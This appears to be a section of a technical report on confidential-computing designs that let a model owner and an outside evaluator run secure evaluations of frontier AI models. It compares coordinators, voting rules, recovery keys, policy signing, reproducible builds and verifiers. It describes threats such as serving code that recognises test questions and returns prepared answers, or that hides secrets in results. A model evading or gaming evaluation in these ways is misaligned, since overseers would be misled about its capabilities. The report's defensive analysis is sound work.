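The evaluator could write a ballot that returns true only if the proposal adds the exact measurement the evaluator has audited and does nothing else. Because CCF reruns the ballots each time, the ballot could also check the rest of the policy, so that the evaluator's vote changes from yes to no if somebody changes another entry first. Contrast's transition hash serves a similar purpose, but the proposer has to opt in to using it.

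CCF records proposals and votes unencrypted, so that anyone with a copy of the ledger can audit them. The host can also read them, including any measurements or release schedules they contain.

The default constitution accepts a proposal once more than half the members have voted for it. In Microsoft's example with three members, a proposal passes two to one. Other constitutions can give members different voting power or set a different threshold for each kind of action. A proposal can also replace the constitution if the current one allows it, so the rule for amendments needs as much attention as the rule for measurements.

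### How Azure Confidential Clean Rooms uses CCF

Thijsman and colleagues criticised Azure Confidential Clean Rooms because a vote in a CCF service can change its rules. Microsoft's *Azure Clean Room Samples* shows complete collaborations, including one in which a client queries a protected model.

The operator creates the consortium and starts as its only member, so it can admit the others by its own vote. Each new member checks the consortium's state before activating its membership. After that, admitting anyone else requires the consent of every active member.

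The collaborators each write part of a contract that names the application and the data it may use. The operator merges the parts and proposes the result, and every collaborator accepts it. They then vote on the deployment template and the security policy that will govern the clean room's enclave. They allow the clean room to access their keys only after this vote.

When the clean room runs, it checks with CCF that the parties still consent. It then obtains access tokens and fetches the decryption keys, which each owner's key store releases only to an enclave that passes attestation. Even exporting the application's logs requires a separate proposal, because the logs could contain somebody's data, and an evaluator would want the same protection for its questions.

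Microsoft's managed version for data analysis similarly requires every collaborator whose dataset appears in a query to approve it, according to Microsoft's *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms*. A query over both parties' data therefore needs both approvals, which answers much of Thijsman and colleagues' objection. However, the service is still in limited preview, and Microsoft tells customers not to use it in production.

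### PALAEMON's board

In PALAEMON, each policy can name a board of stakeholders who must approve any attempt to create, read, change or delete it. The policy records each board member's certificate and the address of their approval service. When a request arrives, PALAEMON contacts these services and counts the approvals. If a board member is a person, Gregor and colleagues recommend two-factor authentication that includes a biometric check. An approval service can also be a program that examines the proposed software.

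The board has $n$ members, of whom at most $f$ may be dishonest or careless. PALAEMON normally requires $f + 1$ approvals, so at least one must come from an honest, careful member.

This guarantee prevents bad changes, but it doesn't ensure that good ones pass. If all the bad members refuse, the honest ones have to supply $f + 1$ approvals themselves:

$$n - f \geq f + 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \geq 2f + 1$$

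To tolerate one bad member and still make progress, a board needs at least three members.

The formula also treats any honest member's approval as sufficient, which doesn't suit parties with opposing interests. On a board of three, the model owner and an honest third party could approve a change that the evaluator considers dangerous. Gregor and colleagues therefore allow some members a veto, such as a data provider that supplies data only to applications whose policy it can veto. They say that in practice boards usually require every member to approve.

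### What voting becomes with two members

For M and E, $n = 2$ and either party might be dishonest, so $f = 1$ and PALAEMON needs two approvals. CCF's default majority is $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1$, which is also two. Both rules therefore require unanimity, so either party can block any change. Setting $f = 0$ in PALAEMON could avoid this deadlock, but then one approval would be enough and each party would have to assume that the other was honest.

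| System and rule | Two parties | Two parties and a third member |
|---|---|---|
| MarbleRun: every holder of the update role | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Contrast: any listed key | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| CCF: default majority | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| PALAEMON: $f + 1$ approvals, with $f = 1$ | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

Adding a third member under the CCF or PALAEMON rule breaks deadlocks, but each original party loses its veto. Once the evaluator has agreed to admit the new member, the model owner needs only that member's vote to change the list.

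Microsoft publishes a sample constitution that lets any member veto a proposal, but its code accepts a proposal as soon as more than half the members have voted for it, and CCF applies the change immediately. With three members, two quick votes in favour would pass a proposal before the third member could object. Requiring yes votes from both the model owner and the evaluator would close this gap. The problem doesn't arise with only two members, since nothing passes until both have voted for it.

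Unanimity also means that if the evaluator loses the signing key it votes with, no proposal can pass under CCF's default rule, not even one to register a replacement key.

### More code to trust

A coordinator becomes part of both parties' trusted computing base, so a single bug in it can harm both. MarbleRun's Coordinator creates the private keys that M and E use to identify themselves, so an attacker who takes it over can impersonate each to the other. MAGE adds only a little code to each compartment, whereas a coordinator is a complete network service with its own storage and access rules.

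PALAEMON is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, but its enclave also contains a database. CCF includes a protocol that keeps several machines in agreement, and it can run JavaScript. Howard and colleagues tested the agreement protocol with formal tools, but their security claims still depend on everything inside the enclave being correct. They also warn that a mistaken proposal can do serious damage because proposals can change almost anything.

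The coordinator also needs updates, and somebody has to decide which versions to accept. PALAEMON's clients can check its evidence directly or rely on a certificate authority that runs in another enclave. That authority has PALAEMON's accepted measurements built into its code, so each new version of PALAEMON requires a new version of the authority, which a board must approve. The authority therefore has a built-in list like the one in the first position, but M and E don't have to change when that list changes.

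### Hosting and restarting the coordinator

Whoever hosts the coordinator can switch it off and may be able to restart it with old data. If both parties had removed a vulnerable version of M from the policy, restoring a database from before the removal would make that version acceptable again.

PALAEMON prevents this with a hardware counter $c$, which can only go up, and a version number $v$ in its encrypted database. PALAEMON starts only if $v = c$, then raises $c$ by one before accepting any requests. When it shuts down properly, it raises $v$ to match.

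Suppose the database's number $v$ and the counter $c$ are both 4. When PALAEMON starts, $c$ becomes 5. If the host launches a second copy from the same database, that copy reads $v = 4$ and $c = 5$ and exits. After a proper shutdown both numbers are 5, so an old database with $v = 4$ no longer works. PALAEMON increments the counter only when it starts because SGX counters allowed at most 20 increments a second and wore out with use.

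The drawback is that PALAEMON cannot distinguish a crash from an attack. If the power fails before $v$ catches up, it will not restart from that database. Gregor and colleagues expect the host to be well maintained and have backup power, and another instance to take over if the first fails. The design also needs a different counter on current hardware because the SGX counters have been withdrawn, as Howard and colleagues note.

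CCF uses several machines instead. A service with $n$ nodes keeps working if up to $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$ of them crash, so a five-node service can survive two crashes. A crashed node cannot resume from its own disk, which might be out of date. It has to rejoin with a new identity and catch up from the others. If most of the nodes fail at once, the members can restore the service from a surviving copy of the ledger, but some recent changes may be missing. The restored service has a new identity, so both parties can tell that they need to check the policy again.

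Contrast runs a single Coordinator by default, and somebody must recover it by hand after every restart. Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator* recommends running at least three copies, so that a restarted one can get its secrets from another after attestation. When the Coordinator recovers, it checks its own signature on the stored manifest. An older manifest that it once signed would also pass, so the owners of M and E should confirm which manifest is in force after any recovery.

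If the coordinator goes down during an evaluation, the evaluation can continue because M and E already have their certificates and can still communicate. However, a compartment that crashed could not rejoin until the coordinator was back.

### Who holds the recovery keys

A coordinator that can recover from a failure needs a key stored outside itself, and whoever holds that key may be able to bypass the policy. In Edgeless Systems' Contrast, the Coordinator generates a master secret called the seed, encrypts it for a person called the seed share owner, and returns it when that person sets the first manifest. The seed is enough to derive every workload secret, so Edgeless Systems warns that the seed share owner can decrypt data protected with those secrets. The root certificate's key also comes from the seed, so the owner could forge certificates that anyone relying on the root would accept.

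If the model owner sets the first manifest, it may hold a key to the evaluator's stored questions. The evaluator can see whose recovery key is in the manifest and should check before it uploads anything. Removing the recovery key in a later manifest doesn't remove that access, because whoever holds that key still has the copy of the seed it received at the start.

In its simplest form, MarbleRun has the same weakness. Edgeless Systems' *State and recovery* states that the recovery key's owner can read the Coordinator's raw state. But MarbleRun can also split the key, so that each party receives its own recovery secret and has to upload it before the Coordinator will restart from its saved state. Edgeless Systems' *Recovering the Coordinator* adds that the manifest can set how many secrets are needed. M and E should require two, since otherwise either party could recover the state alone. Edgeless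 Systems has sold split recovery and multi-party updates as options in MarbleRun's Enterprise edition, although the documentation for the next version no longer labels them that way.

CCF divides its recovery key into $n$ shares, any $k$ of which can rebuild it, while fewer than $k$ reveal nothing. The arithmetic is simple for two members. To split a secret $s$, choose a random number $r$ and give the members

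$$a = s + r, \qquad b = s + 2r$$

working with remainders modulo a prime. Together they can compute $2a - b = s$. With the prime 97, a secret of 20 and $r = 33$, the shares are 53 and 86, and $2 \times 53 - 86 = 20$. Either share alone fits every possible secret equally well. The enclave reassembles the real key, so neither member has to show its share to the other.

When reading the stored data requires both parties' shares, neither party can read it alone, but losing either share makes it unrecoverable. For an evaluation that takes a few hours, the parties can avoid this tradeoff by not storing anything. MarbleRun has a setting that stops a single Coordinator from saving its state. If that Coordinator fails, both parties verify a new one and upload their secrets again, which takes little effort because the model owner still has the weights and the evaluator still has the questions.

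## Who writes and signs the policy

The model owner and the evaluator can each choose which measurements to accept, without writing a joint policy. Each holds a secret that the evaluation needs, so each can set its own conditions and release its key only when those conditions are met.

### Two private rules and their overlap

If M needs the model owner's key to read the weights, and E needs the evaluator's key to read the test questions, each party writes a rule for its own key and doesn't have to show it to the other.

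There is one version of the serving program, M1, and both parties accept it. The evaluator has written three versions of its scoring program. The model owner has reviewed E1 and E2 and accepts either. The evaluator has since found a scoring error in E1, so it accepts only E2 and E3. If $A$ is the set of pairs that the model owner accepts and $B$ is the evaluator's set, then

$$A = \{(M_1,E_1),\ (M_1,E_2)\}, \qquad B = \{(M_1,E_2),\ (M_1,E_3)\}$$

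The evaluation can run only with a pair in both sets, and $A \cap B$ contains just one, M1 with E2.

| Pair that the operator launches | Key to the weights | Key to the questions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 and E1 | Released | Withheld | M1 loads the weights and waits |
| M1 and E2 | Released | Released | The evaluation runs |
| M1 and E3 | Withheld | Released | E3 loads the questions and waits |

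In the first and last cases, one party releases its key but nothing runs. This does no harm because the secret has reached only programs its owner accepted.

Either party can loosen its rule without endangering the other. If the model owner reviews E3 and adds it to its rule, M1 can also run with E3, which the evaluator had already accepted. Tightening a rule blocks later launches but doesn't take back a key the party has already released.

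Each party has to check both compartments and confirm that they are connected to each other. Otherwise the operator could show the model owner genuine evidence from E2 and then connect M1 to a different program. The model owner can prevent this by sending M1 the public key from E2's evidence along with the key to the weights. M1 then accepts a connection only from the holder of the matching private key. The evaluator does the same for E2. Neither compartment needs a list of measurements, because the two parties have already done the checking.

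Each party also needs sole control over its own rule. Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic warn in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) that anyone who can edit the rule for a key can in effect use the key. In their example, an attacker takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the rule and decrypts them. They add that a cloud provider hosting the key service could also bypass the rule. An evaluator testing a cloud company's own model should therefore keep its key and rule outside that company's cloud.

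### What two signatures add

If the parties keep their rules private and the two sets do not overlap, nothing runs and neither party can see why. A party can also change its rule without telling anyone. Suppose the first batch of results looks bad and the model owner drops E2 from its rule before the second batch. The evaluator finds that the key service refuses E2, and cannot prove that the model owner accepted it a week earlier.

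Both parties sign a hash of a joint policy document, and each keeps a copy with both signatures. Any edit to the document changes the hash, so the old signatures no longer match. The parties have to hash exactly the same bytes, since two files with identical entries but different spacing have different hashes.

The signatures prove what the model owner agreed to, but they can't make it release its key, so they are most useful if a contract sets a penalty for backing out. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from a British security think tank, proposes contractual controls alongside technical and procedural ones. It also describes the risks of giving evaluators access as poorly mapped and inadequately standardised, so two parties drafting a policy have little to copy from.

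A policy for M and E could contain the following terms:

| Term | Possible entry | Problem if the policy omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Exact measurements of M1 and E2 | Either party could replace its program alone |
| Firmware | Minimum security versions for processors and GPUs, with debugging off | The operator could use a chip with a known hole |
| Inputs | A hash of the weights, and a hash of the questions mixed with random data | Nobody could show later which model faced which test |
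| Channels | M and E may connect only to each other, and no logs leave | Questions could leak through an ordinary error log |
| Results | One whole number from 0 to 100, sent to both parties | A program could hide secrets in a long result |
| Expiry | Thirty days after signing, or one completed run | Permission would outlast the evaluation |
| Changes | A higher version number and both signatures | Someone could bring back an older signed policy |

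The last row can also contain the voting rules that a coordinator enforces.

The policy needs exact measurements for M and E because their owners write each new version. For firmware, a minimum version is enough, and it lets the operator install fixes without a new agreement. Trask and colleagues point out that both parties have to trust the chipmaker for firmware anyway, and that every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator can't alter it to target one victim. The IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for AMD reference values, has fields for several version numbers and for data that the host supplies at launch. Two parties could use it for the measurements and firmware, but they would have to write most of the other terms themselves.

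Settings can matter as much as code. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025) requires attestation to cover every security-sensitive setting, including the list of certificate authorities that a program trusts. If someone added an authority to M1's list, M1 could accept an impostor even though its code was correct. The measured image should contain these settings, or the policy should include a hash of them.

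The operator could get around the expiry date by setting the clock back, because a virtual machine often gets the time from its host. So the two owners should check the date on their own computers before releasing keys.

### Three places to enforce the policy

Launch is the earliest point at which the policy can be enforced. AMD's signed identity block stops a launch if either the measurement or the guest policy is wrong. The guest policy is a set of permissions that covers, for example, debugging and whether the machine may move to another host.

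But the operator delivers this block to the chip and can leave it out or substitute one signed by the operator. The machine then starts normally, and the only sign of the change is in the evidence, where the hash of the signer's public key is missing or different. Launch refusal helps catch honest mistakes early, but the owners still have to check the evidence.

The block also needs a signer, which could become another point of dispute. Edgeless Systems avoids the problem in Contrast by using a signature for which nobody has the private key. Normally a signer starts with a private key and computes a signature. Contrast fixes the signature at $(r,s) = (2,1)$ and works backwards to a public key that makes it valid:

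$$Q = r^{-1}(sR - zG) = 2^{-1}(R - zG)$$

Here $z$ is a hash of the identity block, $G$ is the elliptic curve's standard starting point and $R$ is a point on the curve whose first coordinate is 2. Two points have that coordinate, so Contrast calculates both keys and takes the smaller. Finding the private key for $Q$ is infeasible, and any change to the block gives a different $Q$. The model owner and the evaluator can each recompute $Q$ and look for its hash in the evidence, and neither gets a signing key by doing so.

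The identity block covers only the machine's starting state. The operator can cover the other terms, such as who receives the result, by putting a hash of the whole policy in the evidence. SEV-SNP has a 32-byte host-data field for this purpose. TDX has three 48-byte fields, MRCONFIGID, MROWNER and MROWNERCONFIG. The Linux kernel documentation describes the first two as unchangeable storage for identifying the machine's configuration and its owner. A patch for the virtual-machine software QEMU, *i386/tdx*, lets the operator set all three fields, which default to zeros.

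As in Contrast, the launch measurement leaves this field out, so the policy $P$ can list both $m_M$ and $m_E$ without a circular dependency. With both compartments on AMD processors, the steps are:

1. The operator launches M and E with $\mathrm{SHA256}(P)$ in the host-data field of each.
2. M receives a copy of $P$ from any source, hashes it, and checks the result against the field in its own evidence. E does the same.
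3. M reads $m_E$ from $P$ and checks that E's evidence contains both $m_E$ and the same policy hash. E checks M in the same way.
4. Each owner checks both sets of evidence against its signed copy of $P$ before releasing its key.

If E ran on an Intel processor, its evidence would normally contain the 48-byte SHA-384 hash of the same file, so M would need to compute both hashes. The parties would also need to agree on which of the three Intel fields to use.

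As with 2cVM's manifest, an operator could substitute a looser policy, and M would pass its own check in step 2 because the hash would match. Only step 4 stops this, because the owners see the wrong hash and withhold their keys. Withholding keys is therefore the only method that doesn't depend on the operator's cooperation, but it works only until the owners release them. After that, the parties depend on the measured software to follow the policy.

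### Signing for code that one side cannot read

When the evaluator signs a policy that contains M1's measurement, it accepts a program whose source code may be secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that every party must be able to audit the source code of the program in the enclave. They add that an audit is not enough if one party builds the program alone, because that party could include something in the finished version that is not in the source.

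A reproducible build deals with this second problem by removing accidental differences between builds, such as the time of the build or the order in which the computer lists the files. In ordinary builds, these differences give the same source different measurements. One party publishes its result, the other builds from the same source, and they compare the results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that every stage has to be reproducible, which usually means compiling the program, assembling the container image and packaging the enclave image. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest rebuilder can expose a substituted program by publishing a mismatch.

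If a build is not reproducible, the Consortium recommends other measures, such as signing and timestamping the finished files. These show who produced a file and when, but not that it came from the stated source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, which takes more skill and gives less certainty than matching hashes. In a public cloud, the software beneath M and E can have the same problem. In *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, Sardar (2025) writes that customers still have to trust the provider for start-up software that is neither open nor independently reproducible. The Gemini pilot had this problem too, and it also included code that the evaluator could not read.

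Even if the builds match perfectly, the source may contain a leak, or both parties may have used the same corrupted compiler and produced identical bad programs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that some enclave build tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker could have replaced them. Rebuilding the program also requires the source, which the model owner may refuse to give the evaluator.

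A reviewer accepted by both parties could read the secret source instead. The reviewer would build the program, check that its measurement matches the one in the policy, and sign a statement that they found no way for the questions to leak. *Elevating Security with Arm CCA* describes a precedent in chip security, where platform endorsements may include third-party analysis and a countersignature. If the model owner agreed, the reviewer could be a clean team drawn from the evaluator's own staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines clean teams as people who can see confidential information but are kept away from their organisation's competitive decisions.

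The evaluator then has to trust the reviewer's skill as well as its honesty. A leak can be a few lines in a very large program, and its author can make it look like an ordinary bug. Each review also applies to only one measurement. *Auditor in a box* discusses replacing the intermediary with a trusted language model in a trusted enclave. This could make repeated reviews cheaper and allow the source to be erased afterwards. But both parties would have to accept the same reviewing model, and a model owner with a copy of it could keep rewriting a leak until the copy missed it.

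The parties can also reduce the amount of secret code by publishing the operating system, the network software and the sandbox, and keeping secret only a small part that runs inside the sandbox. The evaluator can then rebuild everything that controls communication with the outside, and can tell which channels the serving code can use without reading that code. PySyft's redaction tool applies a similar idea within a program by limiting hidden passages to an agreed list of functions.

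Pattern Labs and Anthropic take this idea furthest. In their design, the enclave contains a general-purpose loader with no secrets in it, and the model's architecture and weights arrive later as encrypted data. Because the loader carries out whatever the secret architecture file describes, the evaluator should check what such a file can make the loader do, much as it would check a list of permitted functions.

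Open outer layers can protect the questions, but they don't show that the test is fair. Secret serving code could still return prepared answers, as a false M could in 2cVM. The outer layers also have to let the result out, and a program can hide information in it. A whole number from 0 to 100 can carry at most

$$\log_2 101 \approx 6.7 \text{ bits}$$

which is slightly less than one character of plain text. A 64-bit decimal number could carry eight characters, and repeated runs add to the total. The policy should therefore fix the format of the result and the number of runs, especially if neither party has read all the code.

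### Who writes the rules in four designs

Designers have divided this work very differently. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) gives control of the test to the auditor and a regulator, who agree on the audit code and the dataset. (This is separate from the similarly named proposal to scan secret source code.) The model provider sees neither the code nor the dataset. It checks the evidence from a shared enclave, whose base image and build scripts are public, and then uploads its encrypted model. The auditor checks the same enclave and uploads the test. The enclave runs the audit in a sandbox, produces one combined result, and publishes signed evidence that links the result to hashes of the model, the audit code and the data.

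This prevents the model provider from shaping its own test. The provider has to accept audit code it has not read, and relies on the sandbox and the single result for protection. Schnabl and colleagues do not fix the result's size, so the provider would want a limit like the one above. In the published protocol, the hashes of the model and the audit appear only after the run. If the provider uploaded the wrong model, the evidence would reveal the mistake only after the questions had passed through that model. M and E can avoid this by listing the hashes in the policy and checking them before the run.

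The prototype used Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 model and public benchmarks, so it didn't test how two parties would negotiate over real secrets. It ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's enclaves, where 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a GPU outside an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with confidential computing to greatly reduce the difference.

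Nvidia's reference design gives the model provider much more control. In the *Trust & Threat Model*, the provider defines the approved measurements and the conditions for releasing the model's key. The customer who owns the data writes a separate policy on who may send requests, where outputs go and what the system logs. A key-release authority holds the reference values and enforces the provider's conditions. In the Kubernetes version, the provider also supplies the serving code and the workload image.

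According to Nvidia, the parties don't normally need unrestricted access to each other's source code. They can instead agree on signed files, measured builds, network paths, logging rules and the key-release policy. Nvidia also says that the design doesn't protect against a malicious image from the model provider, and that high-assurance deployments may still need a source review or a reproducible build.

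The two policies resemble the private rules for M and E. An important difference is that the design withholds the weights until the evidence passes but describes no similar check on a key to the customer's data. This omission is reasonable for a company that runs a supplier's model behind its own network controls. An evaluator that sends its questions to a machine in the model owner's cloud has no such controls, so it should add its own key and list of measurements.

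Pattern Labs and Anthropic come closest to describing joint authorship of the policy, but the evaluator's position depends on which of their options the parties choose. With open source, anyone can audit the program. With what they call shared source, the model owner and the cloud provider own the code together, without the data owner. They treat the data owner's ability to audit the program as optional, but an evaluator should require it because, as they acknowledge, the data owner otherwise has to trust the model owner.

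*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, addresses evaluators' need to see a model's internal computations as well as its answers. Evaluators would request these through a standard interface that hides the weights, and a controlled exit would limit what they could take away. The proposal offers three deployment arrangements, each distributing trust differently.

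In such an evaluation, the rules on what data may leave the enclave become the most important part of the policy. One layer's internal state for a single token might consist of 5,000 16-bit numbers, or 80,000 bits, which is about 12,000 times as much data as a score from 0 to 100. Both parties have good reason to insist that these rules carry their signature, because the model owner alone can write them to block the signals that would reveal a hidden capability, and the evaluator alone could write them to collect enough data to reconstruct part of the model.

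The proposal's interface still needs to be built and tested, but a related trial suggests the computing is practical. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes what appears to be the same design, from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. It defines the enclave's workload as one both parties have agreed on. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs with a tool that reads the model's internal states. Confidential computing added 33 to 38 percent to the running time with the tool, compared with 5 to 7 percent for ordinary use. Most of the increase came from the tool, which turns off a shortcut that normally reduces traffic between the processor and the GPUs.

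For M and E, it is most sensible for each party to draft the entries for its own program, which it knows best. The other party should sign only after a reviewer it chose has examined the program, or after it has rebuilt the layers that confine the program. The two parties should write the rules on channels and results together, because a mistake in those rules could expose either side's secret.

### Evidence that would settle the question

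Trials could partly settle whether the evaluator can safely sign for code it has not read, but none so far has tested this. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute let each party approve or deny every necessary computation, but the trial used public stand-ins for both secrets. The Gemini pilot used real secrets, but the published accounts describe no attempt to smuggle them out.

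A better test would have a separate team plant leaks in realistic serving code. Some would copy questions into a log, some would encode them in the result, and some would recognise test questions and return prepared answers. Reviewers would then look for these leaks with the full source, with a redacted version, and with only the open outer layers. The organisers would record how many leaks each method stopped and how long each review took.

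The evaluator could reasonably accept M's measurement from the model owner without seeing the source if the open layers alone stopped nearly every leak. If only full review worked, Pattern Labs and Anthropic would be right to require access for every party. The prepared answers are probably the hardest to catch from outside, because they use only permitted channels.

In a second trial, a leading developer could publish as much of its serving software as it was willing to, and outsiders could try to rebuild those parts and get the same measurements. This would show how much code has to stay secret in practice, and so how much a reviewer would have to reread whenever M changed.

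## Whether two parties need anyone neutral

Designers have wanted outsiders to read M's secret source code on the evaluator's behalf, host the machines, check evidence, hold keys, carry messages, keep the record or settle disputes. An outsider is neutral here only if both parties accept it. If the evaluator hires a consultant to check M's evidence, only the evaluator has to trust the consultant, so the consultant need not be neutral. The model owner can hire its own.

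For M and E, the jobs divide like this:

| Job | Can the two parties do it? | Does neutral software in an enclave help? | When do they need a neutral organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting the machines | Yes, if the chip resists its own host | No, because that software needs a host too | When a party might physically attack a machine it hosts |
| Supplying reference values | Yes, if each can read and rebuild the other's program | A little, by scanning secret source | When somebody has to review secret source |
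| Checking evidence | Yes, for processors | Yes, once each party has checked the software | For GPUs on managed clouds, at present |
| Holding keys | Yes, each holds its own | Yes, for unattended restarts | Never |
| Routing messages | Yes | Very little | When one party could block the other's result |
| Keeping the record | Yes, for their own use | Yes, if others keep copies | When outsiders will rely on the record |
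| Settling disputes | Only by agreement | Only under rules written in advance | When money or reputation is at stake |

### Hosting, keys and messages

Trask and colleagues give the host no special power except switching the machine off, and Thijsman and colleagues allow a participant's own private cloud to act as host. Both designs depend on the chip protecting its secrets from whoever physically holds it. A model owner who hosts M in its own building has unlimited physical access to the chip that decrypts the evaluator's questions. A neutral program can't help, since it would run on the same hardware. The simplest remedy is to host M in a commercial data centre whose operator has no stake in the score.

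Keys are easier, since each party can hold its own. A coordinator is convenient if a compartment has to restart overnight with neither owner present, but the parties don't need one.

M and E can also connect directly, and whoever carries their traffic sees only ciphertext. The carrier can still block messages, which matters most at the end of the evaluation. Suppose E runs on the model owner's network and sends the score to both parties. The model owner could read its own copy and, if it dislikes the score, block the evaluator's. The same problem remains if E sends both parties an encrypted score, waits for both to confirm receipt, and then sends the key, because the model owner could receive its copy of the key and block the evaluator's.

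A website that both parties can read would solve this. E would post the key there over an encrypted connection, so the model owner would have to decide whether to block the post before learning the score. The site's operator never handles the weights or the questions, but it has to treat both parties alike.

### Teaclave's auditors

Apache Teaclave, a platform for joint computation, consists of several SGX enclaves that call one another. Apache Teaclave's *Mutual Attestation* starts from the assumption that users don't trust the developer, so an enclave has to check a peer's exact measurement instead of its developer's signature. That leads to the circular dependency that MAGE avoids with its shared segment. Teaclave avoids it with outside auditors:

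1. All the participants choose auditors they trust.
2. The auditors examine the source code and the finished programs, then sign and publish the accepted measurements.
3. The builder puts the auditors' public keys into every enclave's code.
4. When an enclave starts, it loads the measurements and signatures from outside and checks them before it serves any request.

The auditors' keys don't depend on any enclave's measurement, so there is no circular dependency. If the evaluator changes E, the auditors can sign the new measurement without anyone rebuilding M.

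However, M will accept whatever the auditors sign, including a program they misunderstood. Teaclave's public code also includes the private keys of three fake auditors used for testing. If an enclave is built to trust those auditors, anyone could approve a malicious peer for it. The evaluator should therefore find out which auditors' keys M contains, by rebuilding M or asking a reviewer who has.

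M and E could use the same method without auditors. Each compartment would contain the model owner's and the evaluator's public keys and accept a measurement only if both parties had signed it. The model owner could not approve a new M alone, as it could if E required only the model owner's signature. An outside auditor would be useful only if one party could not read the other's source.

### SRAS and its identical checkers

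Tian, She and Li of Intel, in *SRAS* (2024), doubt that several parties can find an auditor they all trust. They also object to any common relying party, a single organisation or server that checks everyone's evidence, because it could fail, side with one participant, or break a country's rules on foreign services. It would also learn which machine each enclave runs on, which could help an attacker place a program on the same machine and spy through the shared hardware.

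Their alternative gives each party its own copy of one open-source program, the relying-party enclave. With M and E, it would work as follows:

1. The parties agree on a policy that lists the accepted measurements, the permitted machines and who may connect to whom. A session number stops anyone from reusing an old policy.
2. Each party attests its own relying-party enclave from a computer on its internal network, then gives it the policy.
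3. Each relying-party enclave creates a signing key and puts a hash of the public key and the policy in its evidence. The two exchange evidence. Each confirms that the other has the same measurement as itself, holds the same policy and runs on a permitted machine, and then stores the other's public key.
4. The model owner's relying-party enclave checks M, and the evaluator's checks E. Each signs its verdict and sends it to the other.
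5. If both verdicts are good, the relying-party enclaves issue certificates to M and E, which use them to open a TLS connection.

The evaluator accepts a verdict on M from a program running on the model owner's side. This is reasonable because the evaluator has read that program, and its own copy of the program has checked the measurement. There is no circular dependency because the relying-party enclaves are identical and the measurements of M and E are supplied in a file.

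In the prototype, the checks took about 0.59 seconds in total, excluding time spent waiting for messages. Those messages travel over a blockchain, a shared record that also serves as the log. If someone alters a message there, its signature check fails and the enclaves stop until a person steps in.

For two parties, SRAS replaces one direct exchange of evidence with two extra enclaves that both sides must trust. In return, the evaluator never receives M's raw evidence. How much this hides depends on the policy, and the published example lists identifiers for the permitted machines. The example also accepts one party's compartment by its developer's key instead of its measurement, and M and E should not copy this.

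Tian and colleagues criticise MAGE for requiring central development and for forcing every enclave to change when one does. They are right about updates, but the objection to central development is much weaker with two developers, who can exchange their entries and build the shared segment themselves.

### The pull towards a vendor's service

Chen and Zhang's objection to enlarging the trusted computing base is very strong against the kind of server they have in mind, which attests both enclaves and passes secrets between them. It is much weaker against a website that publishes one key or a record keeper that stores hashes, since neither could expose the weights or the questions.

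MAGE also depends on an outsider, the chipmaker. Under Intel's older attestation scheme, the chip's evidence was encrypted and only Intel's online service could verify it. In December 2018 Intel introduced a scheme with published certificates, so anyone with the certificate can check the evidence.

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft led by the American non-profit MITRE, distinguishes three ways to verify attestation evidence. The party relying on the evidence can check it against the chipmaker's certificates alone, accept a verdict from the cloud provider's service, or accept one from the chipmaker's service. The draft does not rank these options, because the right choice depends on whom the relying party is guarding against. An evaluator testing a cloud company's own model should avoid that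 company's service, which the Gemini pilot did not do.

Both parties can check processor evidence themselves, but GPU evidence is harder to check. MITRE's *Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026) lists direct checking of GPUs as something vendors plan but do not yet offer on managed clouds, where the GPU maker's own service checks the evidence. A party that insisted on certificates alone would have to disregard the GPU evidence. That would be a bad choice for M and E, because the weights and the questions both pass through the GPU. On a managed cloud, they will probably have to accept Nvidia's service.

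Convenience also favors using an outside verifier. Intel's *Trust Authority* advertises an "independent attestation service" and quotes a Google Cloud manager who credits Intel's free verifier with making confidential computing easier to adopt. This is marketing, but an outside verifier does save work, because a party that runs its own has to keep its certificates, revocation lists and firmware data current.

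The attestation service is independent of the cloud provider, but not of Intel. Both parties already trust Intel if they use its chips, but a service adds a new risk because, if dishonest or compromised, it could give one customer a false answer. Published certificates are the same for everyone, and anyone can inspect them.

A party can limit this risk by releasing its key only when its own check passes and the service approves. A false approval alone then can't release the key. A false refusal or an outage can still stop the evaluation, but that is much less harmful than a leak. For GPU evidence on a managed cloud, the party has no check of its own, so Chen and Zhang's objection still applies.

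### What the Consortium asks of a verifier

If the parties do use a verification service, they need to know who controls it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Verifier Governance* (2025) compares a compromised verifier to a compromised certificate authority and separates three roles in running one:

- The system operator owns or runs the hardware, and sometimes the operating system.
- The verifier service runs the checking software and answers for its security.
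- The tenant writes the policy that the service applies. It trusts the service directly and the system operator indirectly, and it may demand attestation from the service itself.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. An evaluator that runs a verifier for its own use is both service and tenant.

In the guidance, the program that produces evidence and the party relying on it are typically expected to belong to the same tenant. M and E don't fit this pattern, since each relies on evidence from the other side. If they shared one tenancy, whoever administered it could change the accepted measurements. Giving each party its own tenancy and policy is safer. The Consortium requires multi-tenant services to isolate tenants from one another.

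It also requires tamper-evident histories of policies, cryptographic keys and the verifier's decisions. These histories must show who approved or applied each policy change and which policy produced each decision. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Expectations of Ecosystem Participants* (2025) adds that verifier providers should keep their services highly available and meet their legal duties to disclose breaches.

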